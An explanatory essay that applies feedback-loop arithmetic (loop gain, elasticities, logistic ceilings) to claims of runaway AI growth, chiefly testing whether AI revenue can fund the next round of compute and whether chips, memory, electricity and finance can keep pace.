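# Damping mechanisms in claimed runaway feedback loops about AI

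## What makes a feedback loop run away, and what counts as a brake?

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in one quantity eventually leads to a further change in that same quantity. For example, interest on a savings account increases the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. Engineers, ecologists and economists have long worked with such loops, and many of the more dramatic predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on them. Three loops come up repeatedly in these predictions.

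In one claimed loop, better AI attracts paying customers, their payments buy more computing power (*compute*), and more compute makes better AI. Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that "the cycle compounds".

In another feedback loop, AI systems do part of the work of building AI, so a better system helps build a still better successor. The mathematician I. J. Good put forward this idea in 1965. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes AI development as already speeding up, but states that no system can yet design its own successor and that it isn't inevitable that one will.

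In the remaining loop, the *displacement spiral*, companies replace workers with AI, those workers earn and spend less, and companies with weaker sales cut costs by replacing more workers. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo written as if in 2028 by the investment-research firm CitriniResearch, centers on this spiral and describes it as a loop "with no natural brake".

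### Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and gain

In all three cases, a change leads to further change in the same direction. This is a *reinforcing loop*, which textbooks also call positive feedback. "Positive" describes only the direction of the feedback, so the job-loss loop is positive feedback even though the CitriniResearch memo calls it negative. A *balancing loop*, or negative feedback, counteracts change. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms. A *brake* is anything that weakens a reinforcing loop as it runs, and many brakes are balancing loops.

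The systems analyst Donella Meadows held that an unchecked reinforcing loop eventually destroys the system it belongs to. She thought such loops are rare, because "usually a negative loop will kick in sooner or later". This is a sound rule of thumb, but it leaves the timing open, so the brake could take effect only after the damage is done.

Whether a loop runs away depends on its *loop gain*, which is how much further change one unit of change causes after one trip around the loop. Suppose something changes by 100 units. With a gain of 0.5, the first trip adds 50, the next 25, then 12.5, and the total approaches 200. With a gain of 1.1, the first three trips add 110, 121 and 133, the fiftieth adds about 11,700, and the total grows without limit.

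For a constant gain *g* below one, the final total is the first change divided by (1 − *g*), so it rises steeply as *g* approaches one. A gain of 0.5 doubles the first change, 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and 0.99 by a hundred. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, applies the same formula to global warming: one feedback of a third raises the temperature response 1.5 times, and two of them raise it threefold. A brake can therefore matter a great deal even in a loop that would not run away, since cutting the gain from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final effect. The Earth's climate has many reinforcing loops (melting ice exposes darker ground or water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice), yet Gavin Schmidt (2006), in *Runaway tipping points of no return*, puts its overall gain below one, unlike that of Venus.

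Gains can also change along the way. If the gain starts at 1.3 and falls by 0.1 with each trip, an initial 100 is followed by additions of 130, 156, 172, 172, 154, 124, 86, and so on down to nothing. For the first three trips the loop looks just like a runaway, because each addition is larger than the last. The additions level off on the fourth trip, when the gain is exactly one, and then shrink. The total, including the initial 100, is nearly 1,190.

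A loop can therefore amplify a change without running away, or run away only for a while. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows both patterns in a model of AI research. The model has a reproduction number, analogous to an epidemic's, which is the boost that better AI gives to further research, after losses in the development process, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle when this number is above one and shrink when it is below one. In one scenario the number never reaches one, but the feedback still brings the model's threshold for superintelligence forward from year 96 to year 74. In another, the number rises slightly above one and soon drops back, and the model reaches the same threshold in year 25. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the settings to show the range of behaviour and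 had no direct measurements for the key ones.

### Elasticity, and two meanings of "above one"

Economists work out the gain of a long loop by measuring the *elasticity* of each link, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. If one percent more fertiliser gives 0.3 percent more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that a loop's gain is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that in the compute loop (the figures are invented) one percent better AI brings 0.8 percent more revenue, one percent more revenue buys one percent more compute, and one percent more compute makes AI 0.5 percent better. The loop's gain is then 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.4. A low elasticity at any link lowers the product, and an elasticity of zero breaks the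 loop. When several loops feed the same quantity, their gains add up.

One is again the threshold, but for a different quantity, so "above one" means little until the writer names the quantity. Cunningham and colleagues consider a stock that builds on itself, such as the efficiency of AI software, and ask how the pace of new improvements responds to the existing stock. If that elasticity is below one, the stock keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. At exactly one the growth rate is constant, and above one it rises. A loop gain of 0.5 stops growth at double the starting value, whereas with an elasticity of 0.5 the stock keeps rising, roughly with the square of time.

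### Four things people mean by "runaway"

Much of the disagreement about these loops comes from one word doing four jobs.

| Meaning of "runaway" | What happens to a quantity or change of 100 | AI claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification of a shock | It gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and settles at 200 | Displacement spiral, in its mild form |
| Steady exponential growth | It grows 10% every round: 110, 121, 133 | Compute loop |
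| A rising growth rate | It grows 10%, then 20%, then 30%: 110, 132, 172 | Research loop |
| Infinite growth in finite time | It doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and passes every number before year four | None, read literally |

The displacement spiral cannot grow forever, because employment cannot fall below zero. Its severity depends on how far the loop multiplies the first round of layoffs, and a gain well under one could still turn a bad year into a severe recession. The claim that the spiral has "no natural brake" is much stronger, because it means the gain stays at or above one until something outside the loop intervenes.

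For the compute loop, steady exponential growth is enough. Friar's figures show OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year from 2023 to 2025. Tripling every year for ten years would be a 59,000-fold increase. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proves that this loop alone cannot make capital grow faster than exponentially, provided that borrowing costs something and outside finance stays below a fixed multiple of the capital already in place. The limit on outside finance is the more fragile condition, because enthusiastic investors can raise the multiple for a time.

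The most ambitious claim is about the research loop. Its proponents expect *self-sustaining acceleration*, a growth rate that keeps rising with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the still more extreme case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Researchers use equations with that property because they may describe growth well for a while, before it reaches some limit.

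Ord also shows that the growth rate can keep rising without capability ever becoming infinite. In the usual equation, where the speed of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power, any power above one makes the growth rate rise and capability reach infinity on a finite date. But that equation treats feedback as instantaneous, while real loops proceed in steps, and Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*. If the generation time cannot shrink towards zero, capability can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date. An argument against infinite capability therefore doesn't refute the view that AI progress will accelerate for years.

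### Five kinds of brake

Scarce inputs brake an epidemic, in which each case leads to others until too few people can still catch the virus. Diminishing returns limit a farmer who spends every year's profit on fertiliser, because the first bags raise the harvest a lot and the tenth hardly at all. Price changes slow the growth of a fashionable neighbourhood, where cafés and residents attract each other until rising rents send new arrivals elsewhere. Delays slow a rabbit population, because young rabbits cannot breed until they mature, however much grass there is. Institutions can also react, as when a city closes its schools during a flu outbreak.

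None of these works as a brake everywhere. Higher prices usually discourage buyers and bring in new supply, but Meadows points to fisheries, where scarcity raises the price of fish and makes it more profitable to catch the last ones, so the price is part of the reinforcing loop.

A delay slows a reinforcing loop, but in a balancing loop it weakens the correction or makes it overshoot. Meadows found this in an old London hotel, where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the taps and swung between hot and cold. Electricity supply has the same problem because power stations take years to build, and demand has changed by the time they open.

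Whether a brake is strong enough also depends on the force it has to counter. Meadows gives the example of a thermostat that copes with a winter day but fails once someone opens all the windows. Her other example is the traditional rules on fishing, which were sufficient until boats had radar and drift nets.

### Lower gain, slower rounds and ceilings

A brake that lowers a loop's gain can determine whether the loop grows or dies out, while one that only lengthens each round affects how soon that happens. Confusing the two leads to bad predictions. With a gain of 1.1 and a first change of 100, a loop that completes one round a month will be adding about 30,000 per round after five years, while a loop that completes one round a year will be adding 161. Both loops run away, but people have far longer to respond to the slower one.

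In Burtsev's model, a small gain cannot multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much money and staff a laboratory adds. With a reproduction number of 1.3 and a half-year cycle, the gain can grow by at most 69 percent a year.

A *ceiling* is a limit on the level that the growing quantity can reach. In Burtsev's model, the supply of chips and power is a ceiling when it restricts what developers can deploy, but it does not change the reproduction number. Ord distinguishes ceilings from speed limits. A speed limit such as a minimum generation time can turn accelerating growth back into ordinary exponential growth, which may still be very fast.

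Some of the five kinds of brake can have more than one of these effects. For example, a government could tax chips (lower gain), require months of testing before each release (slower rounds) or cap the size of data centres (a ceiling). A scarce input may gradually lower the gain if other inputs can *substitute* for it, meaning that more of one makes up for less of the other. If the inputs are *complements*, so that a shortage of one limits the use of the rest, the scarce one may act as a ceiling. Diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling. In the equations economists normally use to model research, they keep slowing growth but never stop it.

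The simplest model of a brake that starts out negligible and ends up in control is the *logistic equation*. Exponential growth says that a quantity *A* grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate *k*:

dA/dt = kA

The logistic equation subtracts one braking term, in which *K* is the ceiling:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

This is the same as kA × (1 − A/K), so the brake removes a share of the growth equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. Growth is one percent slower than the exponential at one percent of the ceiling, half as fast at half the ceiling, and zero at K. The curve is S-shaped, and its lower part is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. If the ceiling is a million times the starting value and the quantity at first doubles every year, then after ten years it has grown a thousandfold and the brake has slowed its growth rate by a tenth of one percent.

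## Does better AI earn enough to buy the next round of computing power?

The compute loop has four links: more compute makes AI more capable, greater capability leads to more use, more use brings in more revenue, and that revenue buys more compute. A weak link lowers the gain of the whole loop.

OpenAI described the loop in January 2026, when Friar wrote that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". In August, Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) added that customers' use also produces signals that help the company improve its models, so use can lead to better models independently of revenue. The January article is more useful here because it gives figures.

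The electrical power and revenue columns below are Friar's. The computing power column comes from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's electrical capacity into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Annualised revenue is the current pace of sales scaled to a full year.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100 equivalents | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
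|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | over $20 billion | $10.5 billion | $12,000 |

Revenue grew tenfold in two years and power capacity 9.5-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives the apparent elasticity of revenue to compute:

ln 10 / ln 9.5 = 2.303 / 2.251 ≈ 1.02

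On this reading, one percent more compute came with 1.02 percent more revenue. If each extra percent of revenue then bought one percent more compute, the loop gain would also be 1.02, so each round would be slightly bigger than the last.

The result depends on the unit of compute, though. A gigawatt of 2025 chips does far more calculation than a gigawatt of 2023 chips. In H100 equivalents, OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold over the same two years, so the elasticity is ln 10 / ln 17, or 0.81. That is below the threshold, while the elasticity measured in gigawatts is above it.

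Cheaper chips explain the difference between the two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, a factor of 1.69 over two years. Ten times the revenue therefore buys about 17 times the computing power, which is how much OpenAI's grew. By this arithmetic, the loop kept its pace because of chip improvements that came from outside it.

### Why 1.02 is not the strength of the loop

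A loop gain describes a causal effect, so measuring the revenue link requires knowing what OpenAI would have earned with one percent more compute and everything else unchanged. We can't work this out from the 2023 to 2025 figures, because many other things changed over that period.

For one thing, algorithms improved, so the same capability took less compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast this requirement shrinks, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the main stage of training in small models to tenfold a year for the whole process. At threefold a year, the rate they use in their own calculation, OpenAI's 9.5-fold increase in power by 2025 becomes about an 86-fold increase in "effective" compute, and the elasticity of revenue to effective compute drops to 0.52. At tenfold a year, the elasticity is 0.34. This correction may go too far, since researchers need compute to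 find better algorithms. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

Investors also paid for much of the compute. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was $6 billion, and according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, it spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Customers' payments could not have covered that bill, so compute grew faster than revenue alone would have allowed.

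Causation can also run from expected revenue to chips. A company that expects more customers orders more chips, so chips and revenue rise together even if the extra chips earn nothing extra. Friar describes making commitments years ahead and releasing capital "against real demand signals". Running a model for twice as many people also takes roughly twice the chips, whether or not the model has improved. Friar firmly believes that more compute in those years would have brought faster adoption and revenue. As finance chief of a company short of chips, Friar is well placed to see lost sales, but also has an interest in persuading investors to fund more capacity.

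In 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Yet by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion. The choice of products and customers evidently matters a great deal, and an elasticity that treats compute as the only cause of revenue leaves it out.

### What an elasticity of 0.8 would mean

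Whether the elasticity is 1.02 or 0.8 determines whether the loop fades. Suppose a company increases its compute tenfold and the elasticity is 0.8. Revenue then grows 6.3-fold (10^0.8). If the company spends the whole increase on compute at unchanged prices, the next round of compute is 6.3 times larger, and revenue grows only 4.4-fold. In the two rounds after that, revenue grows 3.3-fold and 2.6-fold. With an elasticity of 1.02, revenue grows 10.5-fold in the first round, 11.0-fold in the second and 11.5-fold in the third.

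Even as the loop fades, the growth factors for compute (10, then 6.3, then 4.4, and so on) multiply to 100,000 if nothing else intervenes. With an elasticity of 0.5, they multiply to 100. An elasticity a little below one therefore does little to limit growth in practice, because chips, electricity or finance would probably run short well before the fading stopped it.

This round-by-round arithmetic fits OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well because they rent most of their compute and so must pay for it again each year. A company that buys chips keeps them, so its total number of chips can keep growing even when its annual purchases stop rising. Cunningham and colleagues say the loop is "self-evidently already occurring" at the level of a single firm, and this seems right. How strong the loop is remains uncertain because several of the elasticities needed for their model have no good estimate.

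### How fast revenue is growing, and who pays the bills

In spring 2026, AI revenue appeared to be accelerating. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of eightfold in early 2026. Todd suspected that growth sped up because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, had become a larger share of the total. It was unclear whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it had caught up or slow to that of the field.

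Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, after rising 144 percent in the second, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue grew from roughly $18 billion to $27 billion. After a spurt in the spring, growth had slowed to an annual pace of about 4.7-fold, which matches Todd's figure for 2025.

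OpenAI's revenue then appears to have stopped growing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same annualised figure for the end of November as for two months earlier, and reports that the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. Two flat months at one company could reflect customers moving to a rival, so they are weak evidence about the industry.

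The two companies differ far more in how much of their costs customers pay. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, and customers covered 97 percent of them. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion for OpenAI from the *Financial Times*. With revenue of $10 billion, that implies costs of $23.5 billion. Customers covered 43 percent of those costs, and the rest came from investors or cash they had already put in. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026).

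So the loop nearly pays for itself at one leading company, while the other depends on outside money. A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, one could say without qualification that investors financed AI laboratories.

However, breaking even describes average returns, while a loop gain depends on what the next dollar of compute earns. Anthropic's accounts give a rough indication of this. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, its operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent between the second and third quarters, meaning costs rose about 54 percent while revenue rose 47 percent. Epoch AI's estimates of compute spending show a similar pattern. Anthropic's spending was expected to double from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third. The apparent elasticity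 of revenue with respect to compute spending was about 1.3 for the first increase and 0.75 for the second.

Part of the drop reflects more expensive chips. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its spending therefore rose faster than its supply of chips. Even so, the elasticity fell from 1.3 to 0.75 in three months, so anyone who projects the loop forward with a fixed elasticity should explain why it would stay fixed.

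A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $10.5 billion per gigawatt, a data centre would cover its running costs and repay the upfront cost in about four years if the company had no other expenses. That is feasible if the chips stay useful for that long and revenue per gigawatt holds up. The second condition depends on the damping mechanisms that affect revenue.

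### The price of a given capability

AI companies sell a product whose price falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

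The price of a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors arrive. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. Neither estimate describes the average customer's bill. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the Epoch AI figure follows models that meet a fixed standard, while many customers move on to better and more expensive ones.

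If the price of an AI capability fell 13-fold, a company still selling that capability would have to sell 13 times as much to keep its revenue level. It could do so and earn as much per chip if a better algorithm let each chip answer 13 times as many questions and the company found buyers for the extra answers. Falling prices therefore weaken the loop only if competition pushes them down faster than costs fall, or if there are too few buyers for the extra answers.

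Anthropic's accounts suggest that the first of these was mild in mid-2026. Nolan reports that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts cut the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That is about five percent of the second quarter's revenue, whereas the benchmark price would typically have fallen by almost half over the same period. The company avoided most of that fall because its customers bought newer models, for which it could still charge a premium.

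In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr raised a different doubt, that AI companies sell at a loss and investors' subsidies therefore account for part of the price decline. OpenAI's costs were about 2.35 times its revenue, so prices that covered all its costs would be at most 2.35 times higher if customers bought the same amount. That would be a one-time increase, while the measured decline is 13-fold every year, so subsidies can explain only a small part of the trend. They matter more for the feedback loop, because some of today's demand would disappear if prices covered the seller's costs.

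### Does demand grow faster than prices fall?

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above one. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 13-fold price cut multiplies revenue by 3.6, while with an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut reduces revenue to 28 percent of its original level.

So far, purchases have grown much faster than prices have fallen, or revenue could not have grown as it did. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 1,127 percent from a year earlier, and most of it came from customers who pay by the token (a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes), according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Revenue is therefore a fair gauge of actual use. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers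 from a year ago now spend, as a group, about nine times what they spent then. Rijo notes that more than 1,900 customers each brought in over $1 million in the twelve months to September, and about 250 brought in over $10 million.

These numbers have several causes. Prices fell, but models also became able to do work that earlier models couldn't do at any price, Anthropic won business from competitors, and many organisations were using AI seriously for the first time. First adoption can happen only once in an industry. Near-daily use of AI more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but the number of people limits how many more times it can double.

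The usual reply is that people no longer have to make each request themselves. An AI agent can work through a long, multi-step task, using far more tokens than a conversation does, and one person can start dozens of agents. Suppliers are building for this, and Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall. If agents find enough paying work, human attention will no longer limit demand.

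That depends on what else the work costs. Another reader's comment on Roodman and Bye drew attention to retries, automated checks and the person who approves the result, none of which a benchmark price includes. Suppose a task needs $10 of AI and $10 of human checking. A 13-fold cut in the price of AI brings the total from $20 to $10.77, and a second such cut brings it only to $10.06. The first cut nearly halves the price and could open a large market. The second saves the customer under seven percent, and demand would hardly notice. Cheaper AI then stops raising sales until AI can take over the checking as well. (Customers who lose their jobs may also buy less, which would tie this loop to the displacement spiral.)

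Chip rental prices are some evidence of whether buyers are running out. Todd notes that they had been falling about 30 percent a year, then rose about 30 percent in early 2026. One would expect a rise if customers wanted more AI than the available chips could supply. By early December, The Information ran a headline about unsold servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, demand has stopped absorbing new capacity at the old price, although more plentiful supply could have the same effect.

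### Competitors that give the model away

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without paying the developer. Its price tends towards the cost of running it. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. In effect, a laboratory has about a year to earn back what it spent on reaching that level. Martindale (2026) argues in *The price of AI is crashing* that long subscriptions offer limited protection, because customers have little reason to sign one when prices fall this quickly.

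The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that the threat from free models is smaller than it looks, because leading companies also keep making any given level of performance cheaper to run. A free model therefore has to keep beating them on cost as well as quality. This is a good argument about market share but a weaker one about revenue, since a company that keeps its customers by matching a very low price still collects very little from them.

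Customers' choices in 2026 support Tabarrok better than the argument does. In May, Epoch AI judged open models such as DeepSeek "not too far behind in quality", yet demand was concentrating on Anthropic and OpenAI, especially for coding and agents. Customers were paying a premium for modestly better models, which makes sense where mistakes are serious, since a programmer who saves a few dollars on a weaker model can easily lose an afternoon to its errors.

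The revenue of the leading companies therefore depends on staying ahead. While capability is rising fast, competition does little to slow progress, and fear of losing the lead pushes companies to spend still more on compute. If progress slowed for some other reason, such as a shortage of chips, competition would deepen the slowdown, because open models would catch up, prices would fall towards running costs, and the leaders would have less money to spend on compute.

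### The share of the value that sellers keep

Customers gain much more from AI than they pay for it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran online experiments in which people chose between keeping access to AI chatbots and accepting money to give them up. Cunningham and colleagues report that the value users placed on the chatbots, beyond what they paid, substantially exceeded the companies' revenues. Todd gives the example of an hour-long coding task that would cost $30 from a person but costs about 30 cents from an AI product, so the seller collects about one percent of what the customer would otherwise have paid.

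The loop weakens when the sellers' share of AI's value shrinks. A low but constant share does not reduce the elasticity of revenue with respect to value. If sellers always kept one percent, doubling the value of AI would double their revenue. But if AI became four times as valuable to customers while the sellers' share fell from ten percent to five, revenue would only double, which is an elasticity of 0.5.

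A low share also leaves room for growth. Friar expects new ways of charging, including licences and fees that depend on results, which would let OpenAI take part of the value its models create in areas such as drug discovery. But a company can collect such fees only if customers cannot get the same product elsewhere for the cost of running it. Its share of the value therefore depends on the same lead over competitors that protects its prices.

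There is less evidence that ordinary businesses have gained much so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. If that is right, many firms are paying for gains they hope to see, and could cut back if those don't appear. But heavy users drive the revenue, and they may differ from the average firm. The survey's averages are weak evidence about the 250 customers that each bring Anthropic more than $10 million a year.

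### Signs that the revenue brakes are weak

The clearest sign that AI earns enough to buy its next round of computing power would be revenue that grows faster than spending on compute for several quarters in a row, while investors fund a falling share of that spending. The figures should combine the leading companies, so that customers switching between them cancel out, and adjust for changes in chip prices. If OpenAI uses up less than the $40 billion in cash it plans to in 2027 and still expands its compute as fast as before, customers will have taken over much of the cost from investors.

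Revenue per unit of computing power is just as informative. At OpenAI it fell from about $20,000 to $12,000 per H100 equivalent in two years. If this revenue levelled off while the price of a given capability kept dropping 13-fold a year, demand would be absorbing the extra output about as fast as engineers could produce it. Rising revenue per chip would be even stronger evidence of demand, particularly if rental prices did not fall after large new data centres opened.

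To measure the effect of competition, researchers could track a paid model's sales and price in the year after an open-weight model matches it. If both held steady, that would mean customers are paying for reliability or convenience that a free model does not replace. Researchers could also repeat the chatbot experiments every year and compare the results with revenue to see whether sellers are capturing a larger share of the value.

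None of this would settle how much revenue extra compute causes, but sudden changes in supply could help. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in spring 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its competitor xAI with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. When that much capacity arrives on a known date and no new model appears at the same time, a jump in sales measures how much the company had been losing because it had too few chips to serve its customers. The gain from training better models would come months later, so an outside researcher with monthly revenue and compute figures could estimate the two effects separately.

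## Can chips, electricity and finance grow fast enough?

AI companies can turn customers' money into computing power only if other companies can make the chips, generate the electricity, put up the buildings and lend whatever revenue doesn't cover. A finished chip can't be used without memory, a building and a power supply, so computing power can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing physical input allows.

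Epoch AI estimated the growth rates and most of the lead times below. A *lead time* is the wait between deciding to add supply and being able to use it.

| Input | Recent growth | Lead time | Effect of a shortage on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Computing power of chips sold: 2.5-fold a year | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4 to 5 to build one | Memory prices and chip rents rise |
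| Electricity | Power capacity of the largest site: 2.3-fold a year | 2 to 3 years for a very large power plant | Sites with a grid connection gain value |
| Construction | Computing power of the largest site: 3.3-fold a year | 1 to 3 years for a very large data centre | Finished data centres command a premium |
| Capital | Capital spending of the five biggest cloud companies: 1.7-fold a year | Months | Interest rates rise |

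### Chips and memory

The 2.5-fold growth rate for chips, from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, has held since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Individual suppliers can still grow very fast. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

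An AI chip needs a logic die that does the calculating, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. AI companies can therefore get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but more memory and packaging has to come from new production capacity because AI companies already use nearly all of the supply.

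New chip-making capacity does arrive, but relieving one shortage has exposed the next. Chip packaging was tight in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expanded its plants. Memory then became the bottleneck, according to Epoch AI. Only three companies make this kind of memory at scale, and in May 2026 the investment bank Jefferies said they had unprecedented pricing power, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). By August memory prices were still rising but more slowly, according to the Chinese financial outlet 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓* (2026).

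### Why a high price brakes growth now and speeds it up later

Suppose a memory stack sells for $100 and costs $70 to make, and a shortage pushes the price up by 30 percent. A customer with a fixed budget can immediately buy 23 percent fewer stacks. The maker's profit on each stack doubles from $30 to $60, which gives it a strong reason to build another factory, but that factory opens two to five years later. The high price therefore limits purchases in the first year, but within about five years it leads to new supply that eases the limit.

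The delay also makes it easy to build too much. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models a market in which sales attract investment, investment adds supply, and supply uses up demand. When investment is too high, the market swings between boom and bust, and linking several technologies can make the swings chaotic. This part of the model explains how a shortage can lead to a glut a few years later, even if nobody behaves foolishly. Roman and Bertolotti did not fit it to chip factories, so it is not a forecast.

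Some shortages of computing power don't show up in prices. A subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month pays no more for using a chatbot ten times as heavily, though the company's costs rise about tenfold. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says this is why usage limits fall mostly on subscriptions. When demand exceeded Anthropic's server capacity in spring 2026, paying customers faced limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so chip rental prices alone would have understated the shortage.

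### Electricity and construction

The price of electricity does little to limit data-centre growth, because chips and buildings cost so much more. If the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre spreads the $38 billion upfront cost over five years, the yearly total is $8.5 billion, including $0.9 billion in running costs. Even if electricity were the whole running cost and its price doubled, the total would rise by only 11 percent.

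The wait for electricity matters more than its price. A large transformer takes over a year to make (Scenarica, 2026, *The Crossover*), and a developer also needs permits and a grid connection. This is why Anthropic plans to build its own capacity at five sites with several developers who each already had access to scarce electricity.

Some analysts think power will keep up. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Patel, puts the power that the United States could add from gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades at 20 gigawatts a year. Patel expects logic and memory chips to be the limits by 2030. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If both then grew 2.5-fold a year, they would together add 15 to 18 gigawatts in 2027 and 38 to 45 in 2028. An extra 20 gigawatts a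 year would therefore cover their growth in 2027 but not in 2028, unless they took over sites that now serve other customers or built abroad.

Data centre construction has been surprisingly quick. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Speed is valuable to a company short of chips. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium to rent Colossus 1, which was already running.

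### Do longer lead times make investors wait?

When OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They would rather fund a tenfold increase and see how much revenue the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. But each step takes longer than the last, so investors wait longer for that evidence. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the chip industry would need new factories, which take four to five years to build.

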